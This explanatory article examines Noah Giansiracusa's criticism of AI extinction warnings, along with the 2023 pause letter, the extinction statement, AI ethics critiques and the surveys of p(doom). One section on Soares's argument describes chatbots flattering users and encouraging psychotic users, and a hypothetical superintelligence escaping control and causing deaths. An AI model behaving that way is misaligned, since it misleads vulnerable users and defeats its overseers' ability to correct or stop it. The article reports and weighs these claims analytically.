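# Noah Giansiracusa's criticism of AI extinction warnings

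## Giansiracusa's work and the two public statements of 2023

Noah Giansiracusa is a mathematics professor at Bentley University, a business school near Boston, who writes and speaks about algorithms for the general public. In March 2023, as national newspapers were starting to report warnings that artificial intelligence might wipe out humanity, he dismissed experts' estimates of the odds as unscientific. He added that AI experts benefit from the impression of power such estimates create.

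Giansiracusa joined a dispute about which dangers of AI deserve attention. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Present harms are the damage that AI systems already do, such as bias, disinformation, copyright infringement and exploited labour. Some critics suspect that talk of existential risk draws attention away from present harms. The dispute reached a wide audience in 2023 through two public statements, an open letter in March calling for a pause in the training of the most powerful systems and a single sentence about extinction in May.

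### From algebraic geometry to everyday algorithms

Giansiracusa came to AI through mathematics and teaching, not from a laboratory that builds large models. He holds a PhD from Brown University in algebraic geometry, the study of systems of polynomial equations and their solutions, according to the Berkman Klein Center, Harvard's institute for the study of the internet, where he is a faculty associate. He told Higher Education Digest that in the late 2010s he noticed many of his students were majoring in mathematics because they wanted to do data science, and he decided to move in the same direction. He was most drawn to working out how the algorithms that people meet every day behave, "even when the companies behind them were reluctant to spill many details", and then explaining them to his classes. The Tech Policy Press profile *Noah Giansiracusa* lists machine learning, misinformation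 and phylogenetics, the reconstruction of evolutionary family trees, among his research interests.

His first book, *How Algorithms Create and Prevent Fake News* (2021), grew out of a first-year seminar on data and society that he was teaching in spring 2020. When the first pandemic lockdowns sent his students home, the whole class had questions about which news to trust, and he turned the course towards how algorithms shape what people read and watch. The book starts with how Google, Facebook and YouTube make money. He told Mastantuono, in *The Mathematics of Misinformation*, an article for Bentley, that people think of them as search engines and social networks when they are really advertising companies. Their software records what a visitor likes, shares and watches, uses that record to predict what will keep the visitor engaged, and chooses the next post or video accordingly, because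 more engagement brings more profit.

Two of his cases concern fake news that prospered without anyone at Google intending it. Google brokers advertisements on other people's websites. By his figures, it delivers more than 30 billion ad impressions a day, so many that software has to decide where they go. Billions of advertisements ended up on the sites of fake-news publishers, who collected the revenue. On YouTube, he reported, the recommendation algorithm accounts for 70 per cent of the time people spend watching. Someone who finishes one conspiracy video gets another by a different maker, then a third, and starts to feel that separate sources all point to the same hidden truth.

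He blamed the companies that keep using the systems despite the discord the systems cause, rather than the technology itself, since the same methods can detect hate speech or push verified news up the search rankings. He did not expect the companies to reform unprompted, saying, "There is no real financial incentive for being truthful." He wanted federal oversight that would make them open about their algorithms and accountable for the results. After reading the book, the Nobel Prize-winning economist Paul Romer contacted him to work together on ways of keeping large technology companies in check. In 2021, Giansiracusa thought that even the best AI found patterns in data without forming abstract concepts or common sense as a human brain does.

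*Robin Hood Math* was published in August 2025. Giansiracusa told Higher Education Digest that he had grown tired of critiques of the technology industry that left readers with nothing to do about it. According to Bentley University, the book covers formulas that most people never see and did not choose, including those behind credit scores, product rankings, search results and social media feeds. Giansiracusa wants readers to learn enough of the mathematics to know what a formula rewards. Publishers Weekly gives the example of the *U.S. News and World Report* college rankings, which give the most weight to what senior administrators at other institutions think of a school. A family that knows the rankings largely measure reputation can discount them if reputation is not what they are after. The mathematics is light, and Kirkus Reviews recommended the book even to readers who freeze at the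 mention of the subject.

Both books treat an algorithm as something a company runs for profit, on people who cannot see inside it but could understand it if they did. In 2021 Giansiracusa looked mainly to government to force disclosure, while in 2025 he was teaching individuals to defend themselves. He takes the same view of chatbots, and the danger he describes comes from companies in full control of their products. Asked how algorithms would shape society over the next five to ten years, he predicted that advertisements would appear within chatbot conversations, and that others across the web would draw on what people had confided to chatbots.

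He also co-hosts two podcasts, *Breaking Math* and *AI in Academia*. His co-host on the second is Gaurav Shah, Bentley's head of academic technologies, whom he describes as the more optimistic of the two about AI. In October 2025, Amstat News announced in *Joint Policy Board for Mathematics Communications Award* that he had won the 2026 prize. The board, which is backed by four American mathematics and statistics societies, set up the award in 1988 for people who bring mathematical ideas to non-mathematical audiences over a sustained period, according to the American Mathematical Society's *JPBM Communications Award*. Past winners include Roger Penrose, Martin Gardner and Nate Silver. The citation, which Giansiracusa reproduces in *About Noah*, praises his "extraordinary contributions to public understanding of the societal impacts of algorithms". The award is not evidence that he is right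 about extinction.

### Rationalists, effective altruists and longtermists

The rationalists, a community around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the internet forum LessWrong, were discussing extinction by AI many years before ChatGPT. According to the blogger Sean Goedecke, Yudkowsky had written papers on the subject by 2008, and the shorthand "p(doom)", meaning the probability a person gives to AI killing everyone, dates from around 2010.

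Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. Some of its funders support work on AI risk. It overlaps considerably with the rationalists, but a person can belong to one group without belonging to the other.

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, because future people count and may be very numerous. On that view, extinction is far worse than the deaths of everyone now alive, since it also prevents all the lives that would have followed. Critics describe longtermists less kindly. *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter*, *Popular Science*'s coverage of the March letter, describes them as moved primarily by the hope of colonising space and reaching almost unimaginable technology, which goes well beyond the moral claim. People can also fear extinction without being longtermists,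 because it would kill eight billion people.

### The pause letter

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is an open letter dated 22 March 2023 from the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that tries to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks. Newspapers and magazines covered the letter a week later, including *Fortune*, where Kahn (2023) reported it in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*. The letter has since received 31,810 signatures, by the institute's count.

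The signatories called on all AI laboratories to pause training of any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to start immediately, be public and verifiable, and include every key actor. If the laboratories could not arrange it quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would draw up shared safety protocols, checked by outside auditors, to make compliant systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The request was narrower than some of the coverage implied. The institute said it wanted to stop only the race towards ever larger models whose behaviour their makers could not predict, not AI development in general.

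The letter presents the dangers as four questions. Two are about whether we should let machines flood our information channels with propaganda and whether we should automate away all the jobs, even the fulfilling ones. The other two concern nonhuman minds that might come to outnumber and replace us, and the loss of control over civilisation. The letter's policy proposals also address both familiar social harms and existential ones. They include new regulators, tracking of large stocks of computing power, watermarks to identify synthetic material, legal liability for harm that AI causes, public money for safety research, and institutions able to cope with economic and political disruption. The references cover both kinds of harm too. The first is a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, who put present harms first, and the second is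 *Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a standard work on existential risk.

Of the signatories, Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak drew most of the press coverage. The scientists who signed included Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, Stuart Russell, who works on AI at Berkeley, and the psychologist Gary Marcus. The historian Yuval Noah Harari and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn also signed.

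No moratorium followed. When the six months ended, the Future of Life Institute collected statements from prominent signatories and warned that the "ongoing arms race" still risked global disaster. It went further in a 2025 statement, which 134,015 people have signed, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that this can be done safely and strong public support.

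### The extinction statement

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a 22-word statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..."

More than 350 people had signed the extinction statement by the time Roose (2023) covered it for the *New York Times* in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton first. Both have won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and Bengio had also signed the pause letter. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind come next. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, also signed, but CIO Dive found no names from Amazon or its AI partner Hugging Face.

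The organisers deliberately kept the statement short. In a longer preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), they explained that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that a succinct text might open up the discussion. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, called it a "coming out" for some industry leaders. According to *Popular Science*'s *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*, he said that even people in AI wrongly believed there were only a handful of "doomers", when many of their colleagues privately had the same fears.

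### A halt and a ranking

Signing the pause letter committed people to something quite different from signing the extinction statement, although reporters treated the two texts as instalments of one story. The pause letter has an addressee, a threshold, a minimum duration and a fallback if the laboratories refuse, so anyone could check whether a given company had complied. The extinction statement contains no measure, no deadline and no estimate of how likely extinction is. A company could endorse it and start training a larger model the same day without breaching it.

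Altman did not sign the March letter and complained that it lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". He then signed the May statement, though Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) pointed out that it hardly had more nuance. Signing the March letter would have meant calling for a stop to the next stage of his own company's work, which the May statement did not ask for. He could still have been sincere, since a person can believe that a risk is grave and think a six-month pause a poor remedy for it. But the signatures on the May statement are evidence of shared concern and very little evidence of agreement about what to do.

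The wording also matters for the complaint that extinction talk pushes present harms aside. The pause letter briefly mentions propaganda and lost jobs. The extinction statement mentions no harm that AI already does, but its signatories did not rank extinction above such harms. They called it "a" priority and compared it with pandemics and nuclear war.

### Giansiracusa's response

Giansiracusa was writing about AI in the weeks when the pause letter appeared. On 17 March 2023, *Scientific American* published his *Three Easy Ways to Make AI Chatbots Safer*, which proposed disclosure and detection rules for chatbots. On 25 March, four days before *Fortune* reported on the letter, he posted a long series of comments, now collected as *Thread by Noah Giansiracusa*. In it he criticized a *New York Times* opinion piece by Harari, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin and rejected numerical estimates of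 AI doom. He has no known comment on the letter itself, and it is unclear whether he signed it.

*Will AI wipe out humanity?*, a mid-2023 essay in Fast Company, discusses the May extinction statement but does not mention the pause letter. Giansiracusa's authorship of the essay is unconfirmed. Tech Policy Press lists Fast Company among the outlets that have published him but does not link him to this piece, so its claims cannot be assumed to be his. If he did write it, his recorded reaction is only to the May statement.

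## What Giansiracusa argues, and how far AI ethics researchers agree

The Fast Company essay describes who spread the fear of extinction and what they stood to gain. This goes much further than Giansiracusa's remark in March 2023 that AI experts benefit from looking powerful, and it is unconfirmed that he wrote the essay. He has written for the magazine, but his biography for a Helix Center event mentioned this in October 2022, before the essay existed, so it must refer to earlier work. The essay's author therefore remains unidentified, and only Giansiracusa's signed work is a safe guide to his views.

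### How two movements spread the story

Within months of ChatGPT's release, public excitement about AI had given way to dread. Giansiracusa attributes this shift to two overlapping movements, the rationalists and the effective altruists, rather than to a natural change in mood. He argues that they promoted a story of annihilation dramatic enough to push out calmer discussion of AI's advantages and drawbacks. The rationalists came first, and Yudkowsky reached a general audience in 2023 with a TED talk and an article in *Time*. Many effective altruists had already followed him in taking up the cause, and they had money. By 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was the movement's largest funder, ahead of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Bankman-Fried funded work on AI safety and championed it in public.

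Giansiracusa thinks longtermism made AI extinction risk look more urgent than it was. If future lives count as much as present ones, a tiny chance of extinction can outweigh a far more likely disaster that leaves survivors. He compares this to ranking an alien invasion alongside nuclear war. He then offers "a cynical take" on William MacAskill, the Oxford philosopher whose book on longtermism, *What We Owe the Future*, came out in the summer of 2022. On this account, MacAskill needed a threat that was neither as obvious as nuclear war nor plainly absurd to sell the idea, and AI suited him perfectly. The evidence for this is thin. MacAskill did discuss AI prominently in interviews that summer, but he would have done so if he simply thought it was important. His book also discusses engineered pandemics and war between great powers at length, which is odd if he was avoiding obvious threats.

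FTX collapsed in November 2022. MacAskill had recruited Bankman-Fried, then a student, to effective altruism and encouraged him to get rich so that he could give more away, so the scandal badly damaged both MacAskill and the movement. ChatGPT came out later that month, and Giansiracusa argues that it gave effective altruists a chance to regain some of the respect they had lost. If the public came to believe that AI might kill everyone, a preoccupation that many people had laughed at would look like foresight.

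The dates are right, but they show only that the movement had an opportunity, not that it had this motive. The essayist also calls the movement's worry about AI "yearslong", and Yudkowsky's papers go back to 2008, so a wish to recover from FTX cannot explain why these people held their beliefs. It might explain how loudly they voiced them in 2023. But the sudden success of ChatGPT would have given them a reason to speak up even if FTX had never failed, and the essayist has no evidence to tell the two explanations apart.

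### The extinction statement and those who gained from it

Giansiracusa has two complaints about the extinction statement. The first is that the Center for AI Safety got most of its money from effective altruists, which a reader would learn only by digging. The second is that by asking people to prioritise the risk, the signatories assume that it exists, which many experts do not accept.

The strength of the second complaint depends on how large a risk the sentence implies. If it means only that the chance is above zero, few people have reason to object. Giansiracusa himself wrote in March 2023 of a "slim but nonzero chance of catastrophic disaster" that some people feared from AI. But nobody would put a one-in-a-billion danger alongside pandemics and nuclear war, so the comparison implies a risk big enough to deserve similar effort. The signatories gave no reason to think the risk was that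 big, so a sceptical reader had nothing to check except their names, though they could hardly have given reasons in a single sentence.

Some of the signatories were chief executives of AI companies. Giansiracusa repeats an argument, which he credits to others, that these executives gain in two ways. Talk of extinction is good marketing because it makes products that are often weak and flawed seem to have godlike power. It also makes bias, disinformation and copyright infringement look too minor to worry about. Giansiracusa cites no internal documents or lobbying records, so he explains how executives could benefit but doesn't establish why they signed. The marketing argument also depends on the products being weak, since an executive who warns about a system that really is powerful may not be exaggerating.

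Giansiracusa argues that news organisations gain too, because headlines about killer robots get more clicks than careful assessments. His example is Geoffrey Hinton, whom the public saw as a hero when he left Google in 2023 to warn about AI, although he had earned millions from his work on it. Giansiracusa says Google had meanwhile fired Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and Meredith Whittaker for raising the alarm over harm from AI.

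That is accurate for only one of the three. Google did fire Mitchell, in February 2021, saying she had broken its rules on confidential files. Gebru says Google fired her in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Whittaker resigned in July 2019. She had helped organise a staff walkout the previous year and said managers had retaliated against her for it. All three came into conflict with Google, so the contrast with Hinton still has some basis, but Gebru's departure was a major news story, which makes her a poor example of someone the press ignored.

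### What the essayist concedes

*Will AI wipe out humanity?* concedes a lot despite its combative title. The essay asks whether a chatbot and an image generator have really put humanity on a path to extinction, and answers, "We don't know." It says the AI of 2023 was not going to end humanity, but that extinction "could conceivably" become one of AI's risks one day. It expresses no doubt that most effective altruists are earnestly alarmed, and ends by telling readers to listen to their arguments without overlooking their incentives.

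These concessions limit what the rest of the essay can establish. People who profit from a warning may still be right, so describing their motives cannot show that the danger is unreal, and Giansiracusa does not say that it can. But because he admits that AI might one day cause extinction, he needs a separate argument for giving the possibility little attention now. The essay's closest attempt is the alien comparison, in which he assumes that the probability is tiny without showing it.

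Giansiracusa's belief that most effective altruists are sincere also fits badly with the claim that they "engineered" the story. People who think a danger is real and work hard to publicise it are campaigning, as people do about climate change or nuclear weapons. Giansiracusa argues that sincere people can still exaggerate when it helps their reputation. That is often true of campaigners, and it is a good reason to ask who paid for a statement before reporting it. The same reasoning applies to warnings about present harms, since critics of AI also have books to sell and organisations to fund.

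### Three rules for chatbots

Giansiracusa's own proposals came earlier, in the *Scientific American* article of 17 March 2023. Giansiracusa complained that everyone seemed to want regulation but nobody would say what it should contain. Mira Murati, who led the team behind ChatGPT, thought governments should be involved but did not suggest how. Elon Musk wanted "some kind of, like, regulatory authority". European officials had been drafting rules for single-purpose AI systems when ChatGPT, which has many purposes, disrupted their plans. Giansiracusa proposed three rules that would apply only to chatbots.

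The first two follow the stages of building a chatbot. In the first stage, software trains on an enormous amount of text by predicting missing words. After enough sentences that begin with a cloudy sky, it learns that "rain" is a likely ending, and it can then produce text one word at a time. The training text strongly influences what the chatbot writes, so Giansiracusa wanted companies to publish it for every chatbot they offer to consumers. A model trained on posts from the forum Reddit will write like a Reddit user. If people knew that a company was training on conspiracy sites, they could press it to stop.

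In the second stage, human evaluators score the chatbot's answers for qualities such as accuracy and relevance. Giansiracusa wanted companies to publish the guidelines these evaluators follow. One of ChatGPT's engineers had described some general principles, such as that the chatbot should be helpful and truthful and not claim abilities it lacks. Giansiracusa suspected that the evaluators, who included low-wage contract workers in Kenya, had received more detailed instructions. If the guidelines were public, people could see which subjects a chatbot avoids and whether it has a political slant. He compared the two disclosures to ingredient lists on food.

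Giansiracusa's third rule would legally require companies to watermark their chatbots' text so that it could be detected. Teachers and publishers were starting to ban such text but had no good way to recognise it, and OpenAI's own detection tool was "terribly unreliable". To watermark text, a company adjusts its chatbot to use certain words slightly more often than it otherwise would. Readers do not notice, but a program that knows the pattern can find it in a passage and identify the chatbot. Companies would register their watermarks with a federal agency, and anyone could paste a passage into the agency's website to see which chatbots had probably written it. Rewriting a passage weakens the pattern, so the method works less well against people determined to avoid detection.

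Giansiracusa said that none of this would slow AI progress or make chatbots less useful. He was therefore asking for much less than the signatories of the pause letter did five days later. He also left a great deal to other laws. His list of matters he did not want legislators to get bogged down in includes autonomous weapons, facial recognition, discriminatory algorithms and the economic effects of automation, and ends with the "slim but nonzero" chance of catastrophe. Several of these are serious present harms, so in this article, at least, he was choosing a problem small enough for legislators to deal with quickly rather than ranking present harms above extinction.

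Lawmakers have since adopted weaker versions of two of his rules. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires companies that supply general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. It also requires makers of systems that generate text, images, sound or video to mark the output so that software can detect it. A California law passed the same year requires developers to post a summary of their training data. Both laws require only summaries, whereas Giansiracusa wanted the text itself, and neither creates a public register of watermarks.

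### Later views

Giansiracusa soon asked for more than disclosure. Bentley University's *In the News* summarises an opinion piece in the *Washington Post*, apparently from late 2023, in which he and a co-author called for regulation that would make technology companies vet the safety of their products before releasing them. Vetting could delay a release in a way that publishing training text need not, so his assurance about not slowing AI does not obviously apply to this proposal. The proposal also brings him closer to the pause letter, whose signatories wanted outside auditors to check the most powerful systems.

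He has worked directly with one of those signatories, Gary Marcus, who is also a well-known critic of what chatbots can do. Hampshire College's *Alum Gary Marcus 86F Addresses AI's Blurred Lines Between Fact and Fiction* mentions an article the two wrote in *Time* about the use of AI to erode social trust. They could evidently agree about disinformation, whatever each thought about extinction.

Giansiracusa has also spoken about who controls AI. According to Bentley University's *Media Coverage*, he commented on complaints that Senator Chuck Schumer's AI summit in Washington favoured the technology industry and lacked diversity. Bentley University reports that he also voiced concern when Sam Altman regained his seat on OpenAI's board. Altman had by then signed the extinction statement, but a worry about one executive's power over a company does not depend on whether its products could cause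 human extinction.

In the Higher Education Digest interview *Noah Giansiracusa, Visting Scholar, Harvard University, Associate Professor, Bentley University, Author*, which mentions his 2026 award, Giansiracusa calls AI's effect on society a "trillion dollar question" that is very hard to answer. The only forecast he is confident about is advertising based on chatbot conversations, which he calls "nearly undeniable and inescapable" and sees as a continuation of the past twenty years of online tracking. He compares AI's effect on research to that of email, which sped up communication but left academics with so many messages that they had less time to think. He hopes this comparison proves wrong. Extinction does not come up in the interview, and he mostly describes companies continuing their present business model with better information about each customer.

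### What AI ethics researchers share with him

Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) after she left Google. On 31 March 2023 the institute published a reply to the pause letter by Gebru, Mitchell, the linguist Emily Bender and their colleague Angelina McMillan-Major. The four had written the 2021 paper that the letter cites first, and they objected to how the letter's drafters had used it. They accused the signatories of fearmongering about imaginary minds while ignoring that companies were already exploiting workers, taking other people's data, flooding the world with synthetic media and concentrating power in a few hands. They also rejected a pause. In their view, companies choose to race to build larger models for profit, so the public has more to decide than how fast that race should go.

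The AI ethics researchers held views on regulation close to Giansiracusa's. They wanted companies to disclose their training data and to make clear when people are looking at synthetic media, and he had proposed versions of both two weeks earlier. They also called watermarking one of the letter's good ideas. He shares their suspicion of companies that profit from systems outsiders can't inspect, a theme of his since his first book.

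They differ over what disclosure is for. Giansiracusa's article addresses consumers, who can pick a better chatbot once they know what went into it. The DAIR authors wanted to hold companies liable for what their systems produce and to give a say to the people those systems affect, including migrants under automated surveillance at borders, artists whose work companies have taken, and gig workers. Giansiracusa mentions that the Kenyan evaluators are badly paid, but the rule he proposes would make their instructions public without changing their wages or conditions. The DAIR authors considered the treatment of such workers one of the main harms that regulation should stop.

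The sociologist Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research, has taken the argument further with Bender. Info-Tech Research Group, which interviewed them about the power of large technology companies and the hidden downsides of the AI boom, describes Hanna as a proponent of community-based uses of technology. *Robin Hood Math* teaches individuals to protect themselves from algorithms that companies control. Community-based technology would give some of that control to people outside those companies, which a single user cannot do through mathematical skill.

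Bender and Hanna also host a podcast, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, that ridicules claims about AI. In a September episode, *Manifesting the End of Tech Bro Manifestos* (2026), they looked for the motives behind blog posts on "superhuman AI" by Bill Gates and Mark Zuckerberg. The description of a November episode, *Don't Drink the BAAJA Blast* (2026), says that American voters had just rejected AI's promoters and data centre construction, and criticises leading Democrats for responding with closer ties to the technology industry and to "AI safety" grifters. That word implies deliberate deceit, whereas the Fast Company essayist accepts that most effective altruists mean what they say, while accusing them of exaggerating for the sake of their reputation.

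The disagreement about extinction itself is just as clear. The DAIR authors treated powerful digital minds as a fantasy that distracts from what real companies do. Giansiracusa accepted a slim chance of catastrophe in March 2023, and the essayist accepted that extinction might become a risk one day. Anyone who accepts either possibility has a reason to want somebody working on the problem, and can object only to how much attention it gets.

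Some critics make that narrower objection while taking a long view of the future. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that investigates automated decision-making, complains in a position paper that people who treat superintelligence as humanity's destiny also make it humanity's most urgent question, ahead of democratic governance, corporate accountability and the limits of the planet. Its example is the environmental damage from the energy companies use as they race to build such systems. That damage will last for generations, so a person can care about the distant future and still think that extinction by AI gets too much attention.

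## Why existential-risk advocates disagree about priorities

Fear of extinction can be a fear for people alive today. In his 2023 *Time* article, Yudkowsky wrote of the grief of watching a daughter lose her first tooth while thinking that she would never get to grow up. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson quoted the line that spring in *If AI scaling is to be shut down*. Aaronson, who was spending the year at OpenAI working on the theory of AI safety, did not share Yudkowsky's conclusion, but he thought it followed from Yudkowsky's premises. Someone who accepts those premises will find it strange to put bias or copyright infringement first, since extinction would also kill everyone those harms affect.

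### From unintended goals to extinction

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set out the premises in their September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares explained the argument a month later in an interview on the Clearer Thinking podcast, *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025). The argument starts from the fact that AI companies are trying to build machines more capable than people, which even some opponents accept. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) calls fears of extinction widely exaggerated, but he also complains that the main companies are racing to surpass people in every intellectual capacity while warning that they may lose control of the result.

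Soares then argues that nobody can reliably give such a machine the goals its makers intend, because AIs are "grown rather than crafted". Engineers write the procedure that fits a model to its training data, but they do not write the resulting model and mostly cannot read it. When ChatGPT flattered its users too much, OpenAI could not fix the problem by deleting a line of code. It instructed the model to stop, which by Soares's account largely failed. He also points to chatbots that encourage psychotic users. If a user asks in general terms, a chatbot will correctly answer that someone with symptoms of psychosis should get some sleep, but when talking to such a person it may tell them that they are the chosen one. Soares concludes that training has produced drives that usually overlap with helpfulness but are not the same as it.

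The gap matters little while a system is weak. Soares compares it to the human taste for sugar and fat, which led our ancestors to eat healthily when such food was scarce. Once people could manufacture food, the same taste led them to eat Oreos and Doritos. A machine much smarter than people would also have options it didn't have in training. It would use the world's resources for purposes nobody chose, and people would die as a side effect, whether or not the machine was hostile to them.

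Engineers usually make a technology safer by studying its accidents, but they cannot do so if the first serious accident leaves them unable to switch the system off. Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI, spoke in September 2026 of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). His warning is alarming but much less certain than that of Soares, who calls building superhuman AI soon, with anything like current methods, a "death sentence".

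The podcast's host, Spencer Greenberg, objected that companies had clearly become better at controlling their models between GPT-3 and GPT-5. Soares replied that a model with the right goals and a model with slightly wrong ones would both behave well in training, so developers cannot tell them apart by that behaviour. He is right that good behaviour is weak evidence, but the failures he cites are limited evidence too. They show that training is imprecise, but not how far a much more capable system would stray or whether its errors would be lethal. Christiano's claim of "meaningful risk" requires only that a large error be possible, while Soares's claim of a "death sentence" requires one to be almost certain.

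Concern about extinction does not require neglecting present harms. When critics called the extinction statement a distraction, Hendrycks replied that it would be reckless to prioritise only present harms and equally reckless to ignore them, Popular Science reported. Few people on either side would reject that, but they could still disagree about how a government should divide its money and attention, which depends partly on the size of the risk.

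### The alien comparison in numbers

The Fast Company essayist asks readers to imagine a one-in-a-million chance that aliens land and kill everyone, and doubts that this belongs in the same category as a nuclear war that could kill hundreds of millions. Multiplying the probability of each event by the number of people it would kill gives its expected deaths. Apart from the one-in-a-million chance, the inputs below are round figures chosen for illustration, and none is a forecast.

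| Event | Assumed chance | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alien invasion, counting people alive now | 1 in 1,000,000 | 8 billion | 8,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1% | 300 million | 3 million |
| Alien invasion, counting 10 trillion future people | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 10 trillion | about 10 million |
| Extinction by AI, counting people alive now | 5% | 8 billion | 400 million |

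If only living people count, Giansiracusa is right, and the nuclear war is 375 times worse than the aliens. Counting 10 trillion future people as well reverses the ranking, and he objects to longtermism for this reason.

The objection does not carry over to AI if the chance of extinction is close to 5%. That would mean 400 million expected deaths among people alive today, so an advocate does not need longtermism. With these inputs, AI is the larger danger, even counting only these people, unless the chance of extinction is below about 1 in 2,700, in which case the essayist's ranking stands. The alien example works only because no company is spending billions of dollars to bring aliens here and the example's probability is hundreds of times below that break-even point.

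Expected deaths measure how large a danger is, but priorities also depend on how much a government's efforts would reduce it. A smaller danger that the government knows how to reduce may deserve the money first. The break-even point also depends on the nuclear figures, and a 10% chance of the same war would raise it to about 1 in 270. Still, people who put the chance of extinction at one in a million will rarely agree on priorities with those who put it at one in twenty, whatever they think about future generations.

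### What researchers estimate

The largest survey of the people who study AI dates from the autumn of 2023. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, collected answers from 2,778 researchers who had recently published at six leading venues, 15% of those they contacted. They put the question about extinction in three ways, each to a different group:

- How likely is it that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species"? The median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%.
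- How likely is the same outcome within the next 100 years? The median was again 5%, and the mean 14.4%.
- How likely is it that human inability to control future advanced AI will cause that outcome? The median was 10% and the mean 19.4%.

These answers are inconsistent. Losing control is one way AI advances could lead to disaster, so it cannot be likelier than all the ways combined, yet the third group gave it a median probability twice as high. The questions also cover permanent disempowerment, which people might survive, so 5% is not an estimate of the chance that everyone will die.

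The same survey offers little support for choosing between present and future dangers. Among respondents who rated eleven worrying scenarios, 86% thought false information such as deepfakes deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 71% thought the same of worsening inequality. In another part of the survey, a majority called the alignment problem, the difficulty of making AI do what people want, very important or among the most important problems in the field. But respondents generally did not think working on it today was more valuable than working on other problems in AI.

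Estimates of existential risk from AI depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a question adapted from the researchers' survey to people attending an event at Harvard, and their median answer before it began was in the 40–60% range. They had chosen to attend a discussion of existential risk, so they were hardly typical. Experts also differ enormously. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the risk at 99%, with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern machine learning, who puts it at effectively zero. The accompanying survey found that many AI experts had little exposure to the core ideas of AI safety. Grace and colleagues found that respondents who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher figures. These respondents may have learned something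 the others had not, or they may have studied the subject because they were already worried.

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a newer survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, covers a catastrophe short of extinction. In May and June 2026, experts estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause the deaths of more than a tenth of the world's people within a five-year period. The median expert put it at 2% if AI progress is slow and AI remains a capable assistant, and at 10% if by 2030 AI can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical work. A tenth of today's population is 800 million people, so even the lower estimate implies at least 16 million expected deaths, over five times the illustrative nuclear figure.

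Support for slowing AI development may have grown too. In another new survey, more than half the AI researchers favour slowing or stopping frontier AI development (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). In a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, about 35% thought slower progress would be best for humanity's future, while 38% preferred faster progress. The two surveys had different questions and respondents, so the comparison is only suggestive.

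### Numbers without a method

Giansiracusa called estimates of AI doom unscientific in March 2023, and they have since become more prominent. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Klainerman lists higher figures from other researchers, including about 50%, with no time limit, from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Shendruk (2026) objects in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that a percentage makes a claim sound scientific even when no data support it.

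The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had made this objection in detail two years earlier in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay in their newsletter, now called AI as Normal Technology. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, but there have been no extinctions by AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk of a giant asteroid strike, though nobody has ever seen one, by using physics and data from thousands of smaller impacts. No comparable theory covers technological progress or the behaviour of governments. That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as "feelings dressed up as numbers".

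A forecaster's good track record does not help much in judging estimates of rare dangers either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who gives the same estimates but never goes below 1%. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million danger 10,000-fold. Such dangers seldom arise among ordinary forecasts, so it would take about a hundred million predictions to show reliably, using a common scoring rule, which forecaster was better.

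Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is a tournament in late 2022 in which AI experts and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate prediction, spent months trying to persuade one another. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction before 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. Narayanan and Kapoor take the gap as evidence that nobody knows how likely extinction is. But 0.38% is about 1 in 260, ten times the break-even chance, and would mean some 30 million expected deaths. Even the superforecasters' estimate therefore implies more expected deaths than the illustrative nuclear war. A reader can reach the essayist's ranking only by using a probability well below that median or by refusing to use such numbers at all.

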